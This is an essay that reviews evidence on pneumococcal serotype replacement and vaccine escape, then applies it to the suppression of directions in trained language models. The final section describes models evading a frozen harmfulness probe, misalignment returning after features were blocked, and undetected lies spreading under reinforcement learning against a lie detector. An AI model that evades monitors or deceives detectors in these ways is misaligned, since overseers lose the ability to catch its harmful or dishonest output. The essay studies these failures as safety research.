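cases = carriers × invasiveness

Suppose that among 100,000 children, 30,000 carry vaccine types that cause 20 cases per 100,000 carriers, and 20,000 carry non-vaccine types that cause 5 per 100,000. That gives 6 + 1 = 7 cases. If non-vaccine types completely replace the vaccine types, all 50,000 carriers have non-vaccine types, which cause 2.5 cases. Disease falls by 64%, although the same number of children carry pneumococcus.

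The real differences can be larger. In Flasche's second survey, the three serotypes that PCV10 adds made up 4.7% of carried pneumococci but caused 32.6% of invasive disease in people under 60. Serotype 11C was among the most commonly carried, yet caused none of the invasive cases that year.

The broadest evidence on disease comes from *Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction* (Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 21 surveillance datasets from North and South America, Europe and Australasia. For each site, the researchers used the years before PCV7 to estimate the disease rate expected without the vaccine, then divided the observed rate by that estimate. A ratio of 0.5 means half as much disease as expected. The table gives the ratios seven years after the vaccine was introduced.

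| Age | Vaccine types | Non-vaccine types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.03 | 2.81 | 0.49 |
| 18 to 49 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 50 to 64 | 0.15 | 1.72 | 0.84 |
| 65 and over | 0.12 | 1.45 | 0.74 |

Among young children, disease from non-vaccine types almost tripled, but total disease still halved because those types had caused few cases before. If 83 of every 100 expected cases came from vaccine types and 17 from others, these ratios would leave about 2 cases from vaccine types and 48 from the rest. Adults also benefited, although the programmes vaccinated only children. Their gains came more slowly, and in people over 50 the rise in non-vaccine types offset more of the benefit.

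Disease from vaccine types in young children fell by 66% in the first year, but disease from non-vaccine types did not rise clearly above the expected level until the second year, and it levelled off around the fifth. A vaccine developer or health ministry that looked only at the first year would have missed most of the replacement.

Only five sites had seven years of data, all in North America or Australia, so the table is weak evidence about the long-term outcome in Europe. The increase in disease is still further evidence against unmasking. A serotype that a throat swab misses can still cause disease, so doctors would already have been finding it in patients' blood before the vaccine was introduced.

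### What the French genomes showed

The most detailed study of how replacement happened is *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Assad, La and colleagues, 2026). It combined data from 2002 to 2023 from two national surveillance systems in France, which began using PCV7 in 2003 and PCV13 in 2010. One system took throat swabs from 12,144 children aged two or under with ear infections, 62% of whom carried pneumococcus. The other collected bacteria from children up to 17 with invasive disease. Carriage stayed roughly stable over the two decades, while invasive disease fell by about 40%, from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000 children.

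The researchers also sequenced the genomes of 2,401 samples from four periods, before and after each vaccine. Sequencing identifies both a pneumococcus's serotype and its lineage, the wider family of related strains it belongs to. Most lineages contain several serotypes, and one serotype can occur in several lineages. When a serotype targeted by a vaccine disappears, its whole lineage may shrink while others expand, or the lineage may survive through members with a different serotype.

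To compare these possibilities, Assad and colleagues built two artificial histories. In the first, every lineage kept its original mix of serotypes, so replacement required some lineages to decline and others to grow. In the second, every lineage stayed equally common over time and only its serotypes changed. The blend of the two that best matched the observed lineages had 82% of its weight on the second history. This percentage measures resemblance to that history, not the share of strains or infections. The second history also better predicted which serotypes would cause disease in 2022 and 2023. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual rates, compared with 0.09 for the first.

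Pneumococci exchange DNA, so a vaccine-type strain can become a non-vaccine type by acquiring another strain's capsule genes, a process called capsule switching. *Mechanisms and impact of genetic recombination in the evolution of Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Chaguza, Cornick and Everett, 2015) cites reports of such exchanges between serotype 19F, which PCV7 covers, and 19A, which it does not, after the United States introduced the vaccine. *Vaccine Escape Recombinants Emerge after Pneumococcal Vaccination in the United States* is an early account of such strains.

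However, replacement within a lineage doesn't require new switching. If 90 of a lineage's 100 strains have a vaccine-type capsule and 10 do not, the vaccine can suppress the 90 and leave the 10 to multiply. Assad and colleagues conclude that this is mostly what happened in France. They found several of the successful combinations of lineage and serotype at low frequency in samples from before the vaccines. In most cases, the capsule switch had probably happened long before vaccination, although new switches may have contributed in others.

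The lineage GPSC10 saw its serotypes replaced twice. At first it consisted mainly of serotypes 19A and 19F. Under PCV7, 19A spread and the lineage grew. When PCV13 added protection against 19A, the lineage declined sharply, but it later returned to about its original level with serotype 24F, which neither vaccine covers. This form of GPSC10 resists several antibiotics, and 24F is now among the most common causes of invasive disease in several countries.

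The French study has some weaknesses. Children with ear infections may carry more of the serotypes that cause disease, though earlier work suggests that their serotypes resemble those of healthy children. The researchers also compared carriage in children up to age two to disease in children up to age 17. Neither artificial history allowed a lineage to gain a serotype it had lacked in 2002 and 2003.

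### Why the benefit varied

In the Netherlands, the serotypes that spread most were relatively harmless. Vissers, Wijmenga-Monsuur and colleagues (2018), in *Increased carriage of non-vaccine serotypes with low invasive disease potential*, compared five surveys of about 330 two-year-olds each, from 2005 to early 2016. By the last survey, the most common serotypes were 6C and 23B, which rarely cause invasive disease. The rate of invasive disease in children under five fell from 20 to 6 per 100,000.

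Total carriage was less stable than in the simple model. It fell from 66% to 49% after PCV7, rose back to 64%, and dropped again to 49% after the country switched to PCV10 in 2011. Older adults benefited much less than children. Their rate of invasive disease fell only from 63 to 51 per 100,000 because disease from non-vaccine types more than doubled. Serotype 8 disease rose from 6.7 to 11.3 per 100,000 in four years, and serotype 8 became their leading cause of invasive disease.

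England later had a similar problem. After PCV13 replaced PCV7 in 2010, invasive disease continued to fall for four years. Researchers had expected this because the serotypes that were spreading had low invasiveness. Then, in 2014/15, disease from non-vaccine types rose sharply, particularly in people aged 15 and over. By 2016/17, total invasive disease among those aged 65 and over had returned to its level just before the switch.

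Southern and colleagues surveyed carriage again in 2015/16 to find out why. Total carriage had not changed significantly in any of four surveys since 2001, and no individual non-vaccine serotype had become more invasive since the previous survey. But the mix of serotypes had changed, and the non-vaccine group as a whole now caused more disease per carrier. Disease can therefore fall or rise while total carriage stays stable, depending on which serotypes spread.

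Carriage surveys can also miss the most dangerous serotypes because so few people carry them. Southern's team did not find serotypes 8, 12F or 20 in any of 650 swabs, although all three were causing invasive disease. Cleary, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in serotype prevalence of Streptococcus pneumoniae in Southampton, UK*, swabbed 4,393 children under five over twelve winters. Serotypes 8, 9N, 12F and 24F together made up about 3% of the pneumococci they found but accounted for more than 40% of invasive disease in England and Wales in 2016/17. The vaccines still prevented almost 40,000 invasive cases in England and Wales in the eleven years after PCV7 was introduced, according to an estimate cited by Cleary and colleagues.

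#### A targeted serotype that persisted

By the last winter of the Southampton study, non-vaccine types made up more than 95% of carried pneumococci. Serotype 3 was an exception among the serotypes PCV13 targets, accounting for 1.67% of the pneumococci found before the vaccine was introduced and 1.27% afterwards. These percentages represent only 7 and 13 samples, but studies in other countries have also found that serotype 3 persists, and it still caused 9.4% of invasive disease in the UK.

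The vaccine was supposed to suppress serotype 3 but largely failed to, so the serotype's persistence isn't replacement. Cleary and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to weak protection in vaccinated children, which in turn does little to stop the serotype spreading to others. Immune escape need not be involved, since a vaccine can protect poorly against a serotype that hasn't changed. Surveys of young children may also miss part of the problem, because in one British study serotype 3 was the most common serotype in healthy adults.

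### Other causes of the increase

The surveillance studies compare periods before and after vaccination, so anything else that changed could have contributed to the differences. Some serotypes rise and fall without a vaccine. *Periodic cycles of pneumococcal serotypes carried by children* (Paulo and Sá-Leão, 2017) found cycles of about three to six years in eight groups of pneumococci, based on 7,463 children at day-care centres in the Lisbon area between 1996 and 2010. If a serotype is at its low point during one survey and at its peak during the next, the increase can look like an effect of the vaccine.

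The evidence for the longer cycles is weak. Paulo and Sá-Leão estimated them from seven yearly samples between 1996 and 2003, which is barely enough for one full cycle of 5.9 years. Cycles also can't easily explain a lasting increase across many serotypes at once. Paulo and Sá-Leão found that serotype 6C stopped following its earlier pattern after 2007 and stayed common, and they think the vaccine and natural cycles act together.

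Antibiotics can favour resistant serotypes, which may have helped 19A to spread. Changes in surveillance can also affect the counts, because hospitals that start to take more blood samples will find more invasive disease of every kind. To limit this problem, Feikin's group counted only hospitalised cases in young children, excluded sites with major changes in surveillance, and adjusted for trends that began before the vaccine. Leaving out serotypes 1 and 5, which cause outbreaks, did not alter the overall result. More blood samples would also tend to raise the counts for vaccine and non-vaccine types together, but vaccine types fell while non-vaccine types rose.

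Randomised trials test more directly whether the vaccine causes replacement, but their results are mixed. Gjini describes a trial of PCV7 among American Indian infants, in which vaccinated children had 0.40 times the odds of carrying vaccine types and 1.67 times the odds of carrying non-vaccine types. Bottomley and colleagues describe a trial across 21 Gambian villages, in which vaccine types were less common in fully vaccinated villages than in comparison villages, but non-vaccine types were about equally common in both. The comparison villages had also vaccinated their young children, which may have hidden a difference. Given the surveillance and the American trial, vaccination is the most likely main cause of the replacement seen in carriage, but other factors may have strongly affected how much any one serotype increased.

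### Broader vaccines

Health services are now introducing PCV15 and PCV20, which cover 15 and 20 serotypes. None of the surveillance described above shows their effects, and the French data end in 2023. Assad and colleagues point out that most forecasts compare the serotypes in a new vaccine with those that currently cause disease. These forecasts estimate how much disease the vaccine could prevent if nothing else changed, but not which serotypes would spread next. The researchers suggest also looking at lineages, because a common lineage that already contains many serotypes is more likely to survive the loss of a few.

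Bottomley and colleagues simulated several broader vaccines for The Gambia, assuming 50% efficacy and that every child was vaccinated. Adding the rare, the moderately common or the most common non-vaccine serotypes to PCV13 reduced total carriage only slightly, because the remaining serotypes spread. A vaccine against all serotypes cut total carriage from 42.4% to 24.8%, because no untargeted serotypes were left to spread. The rarer serotypes still did not die out, because lower overall carriage meant they faced less competition.

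## Why some pathogens escape vaccines and others have not

Even a vaccine against every serotype of pneumococcus would not stop the bacteria from changing. Immune escape occurs when a targeted pathogen changes in a way that lets it wholly or partly avoid existing immunity. In serotype replacement, the bacteria that spread are competing serotypes the vaccine does not target.

Vaccine escape and strain replacement can look alike, because in both, people start catching strains the vaccine does little against. *A Narrative Review of the Molecular Epidemiology and Laboratory Surveillance* distinguishes them by ancestry, so capsule switching counts as a change in a targeted lineage. After replacement, the vaccine still works against its original target.

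Whether a strain's spread counts as vaccine resistance depends partly on how common the strain was before vaccination. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, count the growth of extremely rare variants as resistance but exclude strains that were already common. Some of the French pneumococci are borderline cases, because researchers had found them at low frequency before vaccination.

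### Why vaccines fail less often than drugs

Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Most human vaccines, however, still protect people decades after their introduction. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the disease before any strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people. Many vaccines target viruses, but Kennedy and Read reject the idea that viruses are simply worse than bacteria at becoming resistant, because influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval.

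Their first reason is that vaccines act earlier than drugs. Patients usually take a drug once they feel ill, when the pathogen has already multiplied enormously and may be spreading to other people. A vaccine prepares the immune system before exposure, so the pathogen has less opportunity to produce a resistant variant or pass it on. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold.

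Results with the HIV drug zidovudine suggest that timing matters for drugs as well as vaccines. When infected patients took it alone, the virus routinely became resistant, but healthcare workers who took it soon after exposure cut their risk of infection by about 80%.

The second reason is that a vaccine usually provokes antibodies against many sites, while a drug often blocks one step in a pathogen's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person can have about 100 distinct antibodies to the tetanus toxin, and another person will have a different set. A pathogen that avoids one person's antibodies may therefore fail against another's.

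The record of licensed vaccines may exaggerate the difference, because developers may have succeeded mainly against pathogens that change little. HIV, hepatitis C and malaria vary greatly, and vaccines against them have been hard to develop. Kennedy and Read acknowledge this possible bias but think their two reasons might also explain it.

### Needing several changes at once

Suppose each pathogen in a host has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a change that defeats immunity to any given target. If there are N pathogens and n targets, and a pathogen must defeat all of them to survive, the expected number of survivors is

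N × (1/1,000,000)ⁿ

| Pathogens present when treatment acts | One target | Two targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.000001 |

When a drug with one target acts late in an infection, every patient has about 1,000 pathogens resistant to it. When a vaccine with two targets acts early, only about one host in a million has a resistant pathogen. That risk still matters in a large epidemic, since 100 million infections would produce about 100 such pathogens. A third target would reduce the expected total to 0.0001.

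Multiplying the chances assumes that having one change doesn't make the others more likely. This fails if a single change can let the pathogen evade immunity to several targets. If one pathogen in 100 million carries such a change, about 10 in a population of 1 billion would have it, compared with 0.001 in the table. Pneumococcus can do something similar by exchanging capsule genes, which alters all the capsule's targets together.

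The calculation also assumes that a pathogen gains nothing until it has every change. If the first change helps a little, the altered strain may spread from person to person until it is common, and it then needs only one more change. A vaccine that acts early makes this less likely, because clearing a partly resistant strain before it can spread removes most of the strain's advantage.

Whether a changed strain takes over also depends on how people's immunity differs and how much the change hinders the strain's spread. Suppose a change doubles a strain's spread from people whose immunity depends on the altered target, but reduces its spread from everyone else by 10%. If 5% of people have that kind of immunity, the new strain spreads at 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.955 times the original rate, and declines. If 20% do, it spreads at 1.12 times the original rate and takes over.

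### Suspected failures

*Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018) reviews six suspected cases of vaccine resistance, three in people and three in farm animals. The clearest is Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. The vaccines prevented illness but allowed the virus to multiply and spread between vaccinated birds, so they lacked the advantage of acting early. Experiments confirmed that later strains caused more disease in vaccinated birds and had greater potential to spread from them. Even so, losses at slaughter in the United States continued to fall, and farmers now use improved vaccines.

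The hepatitis B vaccine has a different weakness, in that the immunity it produces depends almost entirely on one small site on the virus. This narrow target allowed variants to appear, and researchers found them in vaccinated people soon after vaccination began. But their prevalence has remained stable or declined in vaccinated populations, and one of them failed to infect vaccinated chimpanzees.

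In 2017, Kennedy and Read suggested that single mutations had let *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed fish, escape several vaccine targets. Their 2018 review makes this example look weaker. It reports that protection came almost entirely from an immune response to the cell wall, which those mutations don't necessarily affect, and that experiments on the supposedly resistant form had given mixed results.

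The other exceptions broadly fit the account, but Kennedy and Read already knew about them when they proposed it. Other pathogens provide a further check, especially the COVID-19 virus, SARS-CoV-2, which appeared later.

### Measles and influenza

Measles and influenza are both RNA viruses with similarly high mutation rates, yet the measles vaccine has lasted while influenza vaccines need regular updates. *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* traces the measles vaccine to a virus collected from an 11-year-old boy in 1954. Two doses still give 97% protection against disease.

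Protective antibodies against measles mainly target haemagglutinin, a surface protein that the virus uses to attach to cells. Measles has several genetic types but only one serotype, so the vaccine protects against all the known types, according to *Constraints on the Genetic and Antigenic Variability of Measles Virus*. In countries with high vaccination coverage, most cases occur in people who have missed one or more doses. The number of genetic types in circulation has fallen steadily from 18 in 2003. In contrast, suppressing some pneumococcal serotypes let others spread.

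Changing the part that antibodies target can harm a pathogen. Tahara, Bürckert and colleagues (2016), in *Measles Virus Hemagglutinin Protein Epitopes*, link escape from antibodies near the attachment site to a loss of the virus's ability to attach. But this can't be the whole explanation, since measles viruses can escape some individual antibodies in the laboratory. *Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution* discusses work by Muñoz-Alía and colleagues showing that immunity to measles relies on several sites of similar importance. A virus that altered one would still face antibodies against the rest.

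Influenza also has a surface protein called haemagglutinin, but its version tolerates mutations much better. Antibodies against influenza are also more likely to concentrate on a few sites, so a few mutations can help the virus evade them. This fits Kennedy and Read's emphasis on multiple targets, but influenza is a poor test of what vaccines do, because immunity from infection keeps its surface proteins changing even without vaccination. Measles has been exposed to immunity from infection for far longer than to a vaccine, and it has not escaped either.

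### A narrow vaccine that has lasted

The vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), a bacterium unrelated to the influenza virus, targets only the sugar capsule of that type. The species has five other capsule types, as well as strains with no capsule. Based on the number of targets alone, Hib looks about as likely as pneumococcus to escape its vaccine.

Before vaccination, type b caused more than 80% of invasive *H. influenzae* infections, mostly in healthy children under five. *Invasive Haemophilus influenzae Disease, Europe, 1996–2006* (Ladhani, Slack and colleagues, 2010) describes a marked and lasting fall in type b infections after European countries introduced the vaccine in the 1990s. By the period the paper covers, other types caused more invasive disease than type b.

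That reversal can occur without replacement. If type b causes 85 of every 100 cases and vaccination prevents 82 of those, 18 cases remain, 15 of them from other types. The other types' share rises from 15% to 83%, although their number of cases hasn't changed. *Invasive Haemophilus influenzae disease in the vaccine era in Rio de Janeiro* reports no sustained increase in invasive disease from the other types, despite a temporary rise in north-east Brazil and a report of more meningitis from strains without a capsule. *Haemophilus influenzae Type a Meningitis in Immunocompetent Child, Oman, 2015* reports that type a meningitis occurs mainly in some Indigenous populations, and recommends continued surveillance.

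The evidence for escape is also weak. In the Netherlands, infections in fully vaccinated children began to rise in 2002, nine years after the national programme started. Schouls, van der Heide and colleagues (2008) looked for escape variants and, in *Two variants among Haemophilus influenzae serotype b strains*, described two forms of type b that express the capsule differently. That difference alone doesn't show that either form escapes the vaccine. Kennedy and Read listed *H. influenzae* as a possible case of resistance but did not include it in their detailed review.

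It is less clear what Hib would lose by changing its capsule. Strains with the other capsule types usually infect older people or those with existing illnesses, which suggests that the type b capsule helps the bacterium cause disease in healthy children. A strain with a different capsule might still spread from throat to throat without causing much disease.

### Whooping cough after narrower vaccines

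The original vaccine against whooping cough, or pertussis, contained whole killed cells of the bacterium *Bordetella pertussis*. Many countries later switched to acellular vaccines, which contain two to five of its proteins. Some of these vaccines include pertactin, a protein that helps the bacterium stick to cells in the windpipe. Acellular vaccines prevent disease but may not stop infection or transmission, so they may lack both advantages Kennedy and Read describe.

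Strains that make no pertactin then became common in several countries. In the United States between 2011 and 2013, they made up 640 of 753 samples (85%), according to *Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines*. Among patients with whooping cough, those who had received at least one vaccine dose had 2.2 times the odds of carrying one of these strains (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.0).

A vaccine can provide substantial protection despite such a difference. If it prevented 80% of infections with ordinary strains, 20% would still occur. With an odds ratio of 2.2, 2.2 × 20% = 44% of infections with pertactin-negative strains would occur, so the vaccine would still prevent 56% of them.

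In experiments, pertactin-negative strains outcompeted ordinary ones in vaccinated mice but lost to them in unvaccinated mice. Losing pertactin is therefore an advantage only where enough hosts have immunity to it.

#### The return of pertactin

In *The evolution of pertactin expression in Belgian circulating B. pertussis strains*, Martini, Soetens and colleagues (2026) tested 432 strains from 2014 to 2023. The share that did not make pertactin peaked at 65% in 2018, but all 94 strains from 2022 and 2023 made the protein. If those 94 were representative, the true share without it in those years was probably below about 3%.

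Before the pandemic, the Belgian strains had lost pertactin through several genetic changes scattered across the bacterium's family tree. This points to repeated escape by targeted lineages rather than the spread of one competitor. It also means the disappearance of a single lineage can't explain the reversal.

Similarly, in France, 117 of 228 strains from 2016 to 2020 lacked pertactin, compared with 1 of 67 from June 2023 to May 2024 (Rodrigues, Bouchez and colleagues, *Resurgence of Bordetella pertussis, including one macrolide-resistant isolate, France, 2024*, 2024).

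One possible cause is that some countries now use infant vaccines without pertactin. But Belgium made that change in 2014 and 2015, and pertactin-negative strains kept rising there for several more years. Its boosters for teenagers and adults also still contained the protein. Martini's group suggests instead that immunity fell during the pandemic because few people encountered the bacterium, so losing pertactin became less of an advantage. Chance may also have contributed, since so few infections remained to restart the epidemic.

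In early 2024, France's rate of positive whooping cough tests was 3.66 times the pre-pandemic rate, after adjustment for the disease's usual cycles. Nearly all the strains tested made pertactin, so its loss is unlikely to explain the French outbreak. *Post-Pandemic Resurgence of Pertussis in Southeastern Romania, 2024* reports 209,674 cases across 29 European countries that year, and notes that outbreaks worldwide affected countries using either kind of vaccine.

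The samples are limited because Belgian laboratories could grow strains from only about a quarter of positive cases, usually those with the most bacteria, and most of the French patients were infants. *Revisiting Whooping Cough* also reports that most genetic data come from richer countries, so the reversal may not have happened everywhere.

### SARS-CoV-2

In November 2020, *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (Kennedy and Read, 2020) proposed using samples from vaccine trials to assess the risk of resistance. That month, Zimmer and Gorman (2020) presented Kennedy and Read's earlier account in *The New York Times* as a reason for optimism. About a year later, the Omicron variant spread worldwide and evaded many of the antibodies people had gained from vaccination or earlier infection.

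Most antibodies that block SARS-CoV-2 attach to its spike protein, which it uses to enter cells. Omicron had about 32 mutations in that protein. The virus presumably accumulated them over time, and some may have helped it before the rest appeared. Omicron would seem almost impossible if the mutations were independent and all had to arise at once.

This outcome is stronger evidence against the optimism than against the account itself. In 2018, Kennedy and Read warned that resistance could become more common if new vaccines targeted single proteins or failed to prevent transmission. The main COVID-19 vaccines target the spike protein, and the World Health Organization (WHO) still wants vaccines that do more to prevent infection and transmission. But infection also put pressure on the virus. *Integrated surveillance in Kilifi reveals continued SARS-CoV-2 circulation* attributes Omicron's rapid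 diversification to population immunity, which came from both infection and vaccination, and surveillance can't readily separate the two.

In *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*, Shakya, Ma and colleagues (2026) count three occasions when a new family of variants displaced the previous one in the United States. The third of these new families, JN.1, has circulated there since January 2024. They found no further displacement in the 2024–25 or 2025–26 seasons.

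The COVID-19 variant BA.3.2 shows why avoiding antibodies may not be enough for a variant to displace others. It descends from a branch of Omicron that circulated briefly in 2021 and 2022, and its spike gene has 70 to 75 differences from those of JN.1 and a close descendant. In one laboratory study, antibodies from the 2025–26 vaccine worked less well against BA.3.2 than against any of the six other variants tested. By February 2026, at least 23 countries had reported it, and it had reached about 30% of sequenced samples in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Yet it did not quickly displace the JN.1 family, which continued to circulate alongside it. Laboratory studies found that BA.3.2 was worse at attaching to and entering cells, possibly because of the changes to its spike.

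In May, WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) reported that BA.3.2's share was still increasing worldwide, without a substantial rise in disease. Vaccines matched to the JN.1 family continued to add protection against symptomatic and severe illness, but there were no estimates yet of their effectiveness in places where BA.3.2 was dominant. Many countries now sequence few samples.

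A variant can spread for reasons other than immune escape. In Ontario, PJ.2.1, a member of the JN.1 family, rose from 3.1% to 13.0% of sequenced cases (about 3 cases to 30) between two four-week periods in summer 2026, according to Public Health Ontario's *SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance in Ontario* (2026). WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* found that PJ.2.1 avoids antibodies only slightly better than its competitors but attaches strongly to cells, so its growth is weak evidence of immune escape.

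Updating the vaccine means choosing which variants to cover. WHO recommended a vaccine based on LP.8.1, while Reuters' *EMA recommends next season's COVID vaccines should target XFG variant* (2026) reports that European regulators and a US advisory panel preferred XFG. LP.8.1 and XFG both belong to the JN.1 family. In mice with no previous immunity, a vaccine based on BA.3.2 produced a weaker response that worked almost entirely against BA.3.2. Switching to it could therefore reduce protection against the variants that still cause most infections.

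Antibodies are also only part of immunity. *Broad and robust T cell immunity compensates the population immune barrier* reports that T cells, which attack infected cells, can partly make up for Omicron's escape from antibodies. The participants were mostly Chinese and had mainly received inactivated vaccines, so the result may not apply equally to other populations or vaccines.

### When narrow pressure has led to escape

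Escape strains have spread widely when the pathogen could still infect and pass between immune hosts, and when avoiding immunity helped the strain more than the change harmed it in other ways. Pertactin loss before the pandemic and the early Omicron variants both meet these conditions. Evading part of the immune response was enough for these strains to spread.

That balance can shift without any change in the vaccine's target. In Belgium and France, pertactin-negative strains nearly disappeared after a period when immunity had probably fallen. A weaker ability to enter cells may also offset much of the advantage BA.3.2 gains by avoiding antibodies, though further evolution could reduce that weakness.

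Vaccine escape has remained rare or limited when the altered pathogen had little advantage across the whole population, as with hepatitis B, or when immunity acted on several sites that the pathogen could not easily change, as with measles. Measles meets both conditions, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

The lasting success of the Hib vaccine is harder to explain because its target is narrow. The vaccine reduces carriage, which gives the bacterium fewer opportunities to change, but pneumococcal vaccines do the same. A more likely explanation is that *H. influenzae* has fewer capsule types that could replace the one the vaccine targets. Many pneumococcal capsule types spread well in children, while the five other *H. influenzae* types seldom cause disease in healthy children. If so, the risk that a pathogen will escape a narrow vaccine depends on how many workable alternatives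 it has, as well as on how many targets the vaccine covers.

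## How far the vaccine record applies to trained models

A penalty on one direction in a model, like a vaccine against one serotype, doesn't target the alternatives. Researchers have decades of evidence about what happens after vaccination but only a few years of evidence about models, so the vaccine record could help predict what models will do. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between serotype replacement and the suppression of directions in a language model, so the one made here has not been tested or criticised.

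The closest published work is *Is suppressing AI anti-patterns making them more dangerous*, a LessWrong forum post that compares a model to an immune system. It argues that safety training leaves harmful patterns dormant, where the model can no longer recognise them, and likens this to immunosuppression. But immunosuppression weakens the body's defences, while safety training is meant to weaken the misbehaviour, and the post doesn't cover whether other patterns spread. *RAILS* (2021) describes a classifier that treats test inputs as antigens, the molecules an immune system recognises, and imitates how immune cells adapt to them. Alignment researchers also use the term "inoculation", but in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) it means a kind of training prompt.

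### When an analogy supports a prediction

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) discusses the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer resemblance is not a better reason to expect life there.

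The encyclopedia also gives the philosopher Paul Bartha's two conditions for an argument by analogy. In the familiar case, something must connect the known similarities to the feature being predicted, and no known difference may break that connection in the new case. For pneumococcus, the connection is causal, because the targeted serotypes had been keeping others out of children's throats, and the others spread when the vaccine suppressed them. The analogy supports a prediction about models only if directions in a model's internal representations suppress each other in some similar way.

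John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each depends on particular facts. For example, heat flows from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid would, so scientists wrongly concluded that the total amount of heat never changes. Heat can in fact be converted into work. In pneumococcal replacement, the total number of children who carry the bacterium often does change little. But there is no known reason for a model's total misbehaviour to stay constant, and it fell sharply in BLOCK-EM's first epoch.

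According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy can make a hypothesis worth investigating or give it some degree of probability. The vaccine record can justify investigating whether suppressed behaviour returns in models, but it can't provide the rate at which it will return.

### Do directions compete?

Some evidence that representations can compete inside a model comes from very small networks. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. These networks learn to arrange the numbers in circles. Many different circles are possible, and all of them are faintly present before training, but only three to five survive it. Circles that started out stronger were more likely to survive, and networks that had more dimensions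 to represent each number kept more circles. The researchers compare this to species competing for limited resources.

Unlike serotypes, the circles also depended on each other. One alone could not do the task, and the network needed three to bring its error close to zero. In another test, Ding and colleagues made two circles strong at the start and set the rest almost to zero, yet training sometimes revived one of the others. An alternative that starts near zero may therefore still come into use. But the researchers adjusted the circles before training began, while a vaccine suppresses strains that are already established.

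A simple calculation shows how training itself could produce competition. Suppose two routes contribute amounts a and b to a behaviour, and the training data reward a total of 1. The loss is

(1 − a − b)²

and gradient descent pushes each route in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − a − b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, there is no shortfall and b stays where it is. If a developer then holds a at zero, the shortfall is 0.9, and b grows until it reaches 1. This is replacement, and the shortfall acts as the niche.

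### Removing the niche

If the developer also changes the data to reward a total of 0, the push on b becomes negative and b shrinks instead of growing. Developers can sometimes do the same in practice by fixing the grading or changing the training data so that misbehaviour is no longer rewarded. Vaccination programmes have no equivalent, because pneumococcus can still colonise children's throats. This is the most important difference between the two cases, because removing the reward removes the cause of the replacement.

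It helps only when developers know what rewards the behaviour. If users prefer flattery, for instance, their ratings will keep rewarding sycophancy. In BLOCK-EM, the misbehaviour that returned was rewarded only indirectly, if at all.

Removing the reward for a behaviour may also fail to eliminate it. A strain dies out when it stops infecting people, but a behaviour can remain in a model's weights without being rewarded. The models trained against a frozen harmfulness probe kept giving harmful answers that nothing in the training rewarded.

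### Replacement or escape?

Replacement resembles a model using an existing alternative route more, while escape resembles a change in the targeted representation itself. Epidemiologists can tell the two apart by tracing a strain's ancestry, but that doesn't work inside a model because every change happens to the same network. Researchers would instead have to find out whether the alternative route existed before the training and whether the original signal still has the same function.

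| Experiment | Closest counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK-EM over several epochs | Replacement | Misalignment returned despite a low penalty, and other features could produce it |
| Frozen harmfulness probe | Escape | Activations crossed the probe's boundary, but a new probe could still read them |
| Updated harmfulness probe | Updated vaccine | The probe followed the shift, and harmful answers became rarer |
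| Reinforcement learning against a lie detector | Replacement, but among replies | Kinds of lie that the detector missed became common |
| Image classifiers with several shortcuts | Usually neither | Uncorrected shortcuts mostly kept their existing influence |

BLOCK-EM's place in the table is tentative, because the result would look more like escape if the blocked features had changed their meaning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu scored each feature in the second set by adding how much misalignment it can cause in the original model to how much it can repair in the model that became misaligned again. The first part of the score could help to settle whether the alternative routes were there from the start. A high value would mean that they were, just as French children already carried most of the successful pneumococcal strains before vaccination. But the published average combines the two parts, so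 it doesn't show the value of the first.

*The evolutionary epidemiology of pathogens during vaccination campaigns* (2021) lists several forms of escape: changing a targeted molecule, no longer making it, and moving to tissues that the immune system protects less actively. The frozen-probe result is most like changing the molecule, although the activations for harmless replies moved too. Moving to another tissue is a little like moving a computation to layers that the penalty doesn't reach. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the later layers, so its return didn't require such a move.

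Updating the harmfulness probe worked better than updating influenza vaccines, which has not stopped the virus from circulating. One reason may be that the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, before the model could change much. Another may be that the model gained nothing from harmful answers, while an influenza virus has to keep infecting people to survive.

Reinforcement learning is the closest match to a population of strains, because kinds of reply that score well become more common and the rest become rarer. Undetected lies spread this way in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. But the competition was between kinds of reply, so the experiment isn't evidence that one internal direction replaced another.

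### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Natural selection and gradient descent have some mathematics in common. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a law, derived by a researcher named Frank, that covers both:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

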